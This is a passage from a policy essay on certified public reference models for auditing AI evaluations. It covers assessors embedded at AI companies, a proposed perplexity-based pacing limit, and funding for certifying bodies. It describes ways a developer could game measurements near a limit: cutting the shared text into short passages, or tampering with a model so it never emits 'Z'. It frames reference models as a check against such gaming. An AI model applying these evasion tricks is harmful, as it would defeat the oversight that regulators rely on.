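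Article 92 requires the Commission to set out the arrangements for evaluations in further legislation, which could require a check on a reference model. Article 55 obliges companies whose models pose systemic risks to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If a widely accepted protocol included a reference model, a company that left it out would have to explain why.

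### An assessor inside the company

A reference model would be easiest to use where an outside assessor already works inside an AI company. The assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Bring the reference model's files and check their hashes against the certificate.
2. Run the test on the reference, with the same prompts, tools and grader that the closed model will get.
3. Compare the score with the certified value, and look for the fault if they disagree.
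4. Run the test on the closed model and record which configuration the company supplied.
5. Run the reference again, in case something changed during the work.
6. Report the results for both models, including any failed runs.

With invented figures, the report might contain these results:

| | Reference model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Certified score | 62.0% ± 1.2 | None |
| Assessor's score | 61.4% ± 1.0 | 78.5% ± 1.0 |
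| Repeat at the end | 61.8% ± 1.0 | Not repeated |

The first reading of the reference model is 0.6 points below the certified score, well within the combined margin of about 1.6 points. The assessor therefore reports the closed model's score without a correction.

The reference is also useful if the company disputes the result. Suppose the company says its model scores 85% on the same test. The regulator can ask it to run the reference with the set-up it used for its own model. If the reference scores 69%, the company's set-up is more generous in general, perhaps because its grader accepts vaguer answers. If the reference scores 62%, the extra points probably come from something that affects only the closed model, such as a higher reasoning-effort setting. The regulator could then ask which setting customers get.

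A company's serving software may run only the company's own models, so the assessor would have to run the reference model with a separate program. The check would then miss faults in the software that serves the closed model.

Both leading US AI companies now have assessors who could certify a reference model. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to cover such evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

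These assessors could use a reference model, although this is an inference, since neither company is known to have planned it. It would fit the agreed terms. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A public model's score on a public test contains no company secrets, so the assessors should be able to publish that score in full. Readers would then at least know whether the assessor's set-up worked, even if the company had removed details about its own model.

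### A limit based on perplexity

A proposal from November 2026 would make comparable measurements much more important. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring AI.

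Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. If *L* is the average loss per token, then

perplexity = e<sup>*L*</sup>

According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. That gives a perplexity of about 2.7 (lower is better), so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

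OpenAI measured this on its internal source code, which outsiders don't have. Anthropic responded with a curve for its models, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company used its own data and units.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the tokenizer is part of the problem. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-character text equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.90. The second's splits it into 800 longer tokens, so its loss per token is about 1.13 and it looks worse. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.225 for both.

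A shared text would solve the problem of different datasets. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could produce one fairly easily, and note that Pachocki did not name anyone to judge compliance. NPL offers standard datasets, so a metrology institute would be a natural choice, at least for producing the text.

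Even with a shared text and unit, companies could measure differently. A company close to the limit would benefit from making its model look worse at prediction than it was. It could, for example, cut the text into short passages, so that the model has fewer earlier words to predict from.

A reference model could expose this. Suppose its certified loss on the shared text is 0.250 per character, but the company's program gives 0.262, which is almost 5% too high. If the program then gives 0.200 for the company's new model, the true figure may be about 0.191, which would cross a limit of 0.195. The company should fix the program and measure again. A fully documented model would be particularly suitable as the reference because the institute could search its training data to check that the shared text was not in it.

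The reference could not expose tampering with the new model itself. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter "Z". Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. They expect that subtler tricks are possible, and want technical auditors to read the training code and data.

Anthropic's main objection is that perplexity misses too much. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic also worries that a limit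 would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Evidence from public models supports the first point. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The result was about the same for code, web pages and mixed text, so the choice of shared text may matter less than feared.

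Pachocki had already acknowledged that companies are difficult to compare and that progress is also made outside pretraining, so the objections are mainly a reason to add other measurements. A regulator could ask for the model's loss after pretraining and the finished model's scores on capability tests. The loss would need a reference model that has only been pretrained, and the scores would need one that has also been fine-tuned.

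### Independence and upkeep

The computing needed to certify a score is cheap. If three laboratories each ran a test of 1,000 problems ten times, and the model wrote 10,000 tokens per problem, the total would be 300 million tokens, or $300 at $1 per million. Thirty runs of an agent test with 70 tasks, at 2.5 million tokens per task, would cost about $5,250 at the same price. Staff would cost far more. Five people at $200,000 each would take up a tenth of CAISI's budget, and they would be needed every year to test new software, answer evaluators' questions and prepare replacements.

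A certifying body could fund its work by charging for a service, such as running a blind comparison and issuing a letter with the result. It would then depend on fees from the evaluators it checks, as proficiency testing providers already do. Selling the reference itself is not a promising way to raise money because anyone can copy a public model, whereas NIST can charge for oyster tissue because laboratories use it up.

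The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a US federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and fund their work through fees from companies that opt in. Such a body could require auditors to reproduce a certified score before accrediting them. It could also pay for the reference model out of the same fees, which would spread the cost more widely. But a company unhappy with the results could presumably opt out again, so the reference model would need several years' money in reserve.

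Companies could also act without a new law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September under which an independent outsider should assess each company's safety controls. The signatories, who include the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could adopt a common reference model at these meetings, but they would be choosing the standard by which their own products are judged.

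Government bodies have conflicts of interest too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. In Europe, the JRC and the AI Office are both part of the Commission, so the same institution would certify the reference model and use it against companies.

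Political pressure on the value assigned to a public reference model is a manageable problem. If a government pressed its institute to certify a score that suited it, any competent laboratory could download the model, repeat the test and show that the score was wrong. Such pressure would be even less useful if institutes in several countries measured the value from the start.

Neglect is a more likely problem for reference models than corruption. The organisations that release fully documented models have no obligation to keep the files online or answer questions about them, and a new model usually attracts more attention than the upkeep of an old one. Funders should therefore commit to supporting a reference model for the whole period stated on its certificate and to paying for side-by-side tests with its successor. If they fund only the first measurements, evaluators may build their checks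 around a reference that nobody can renew.
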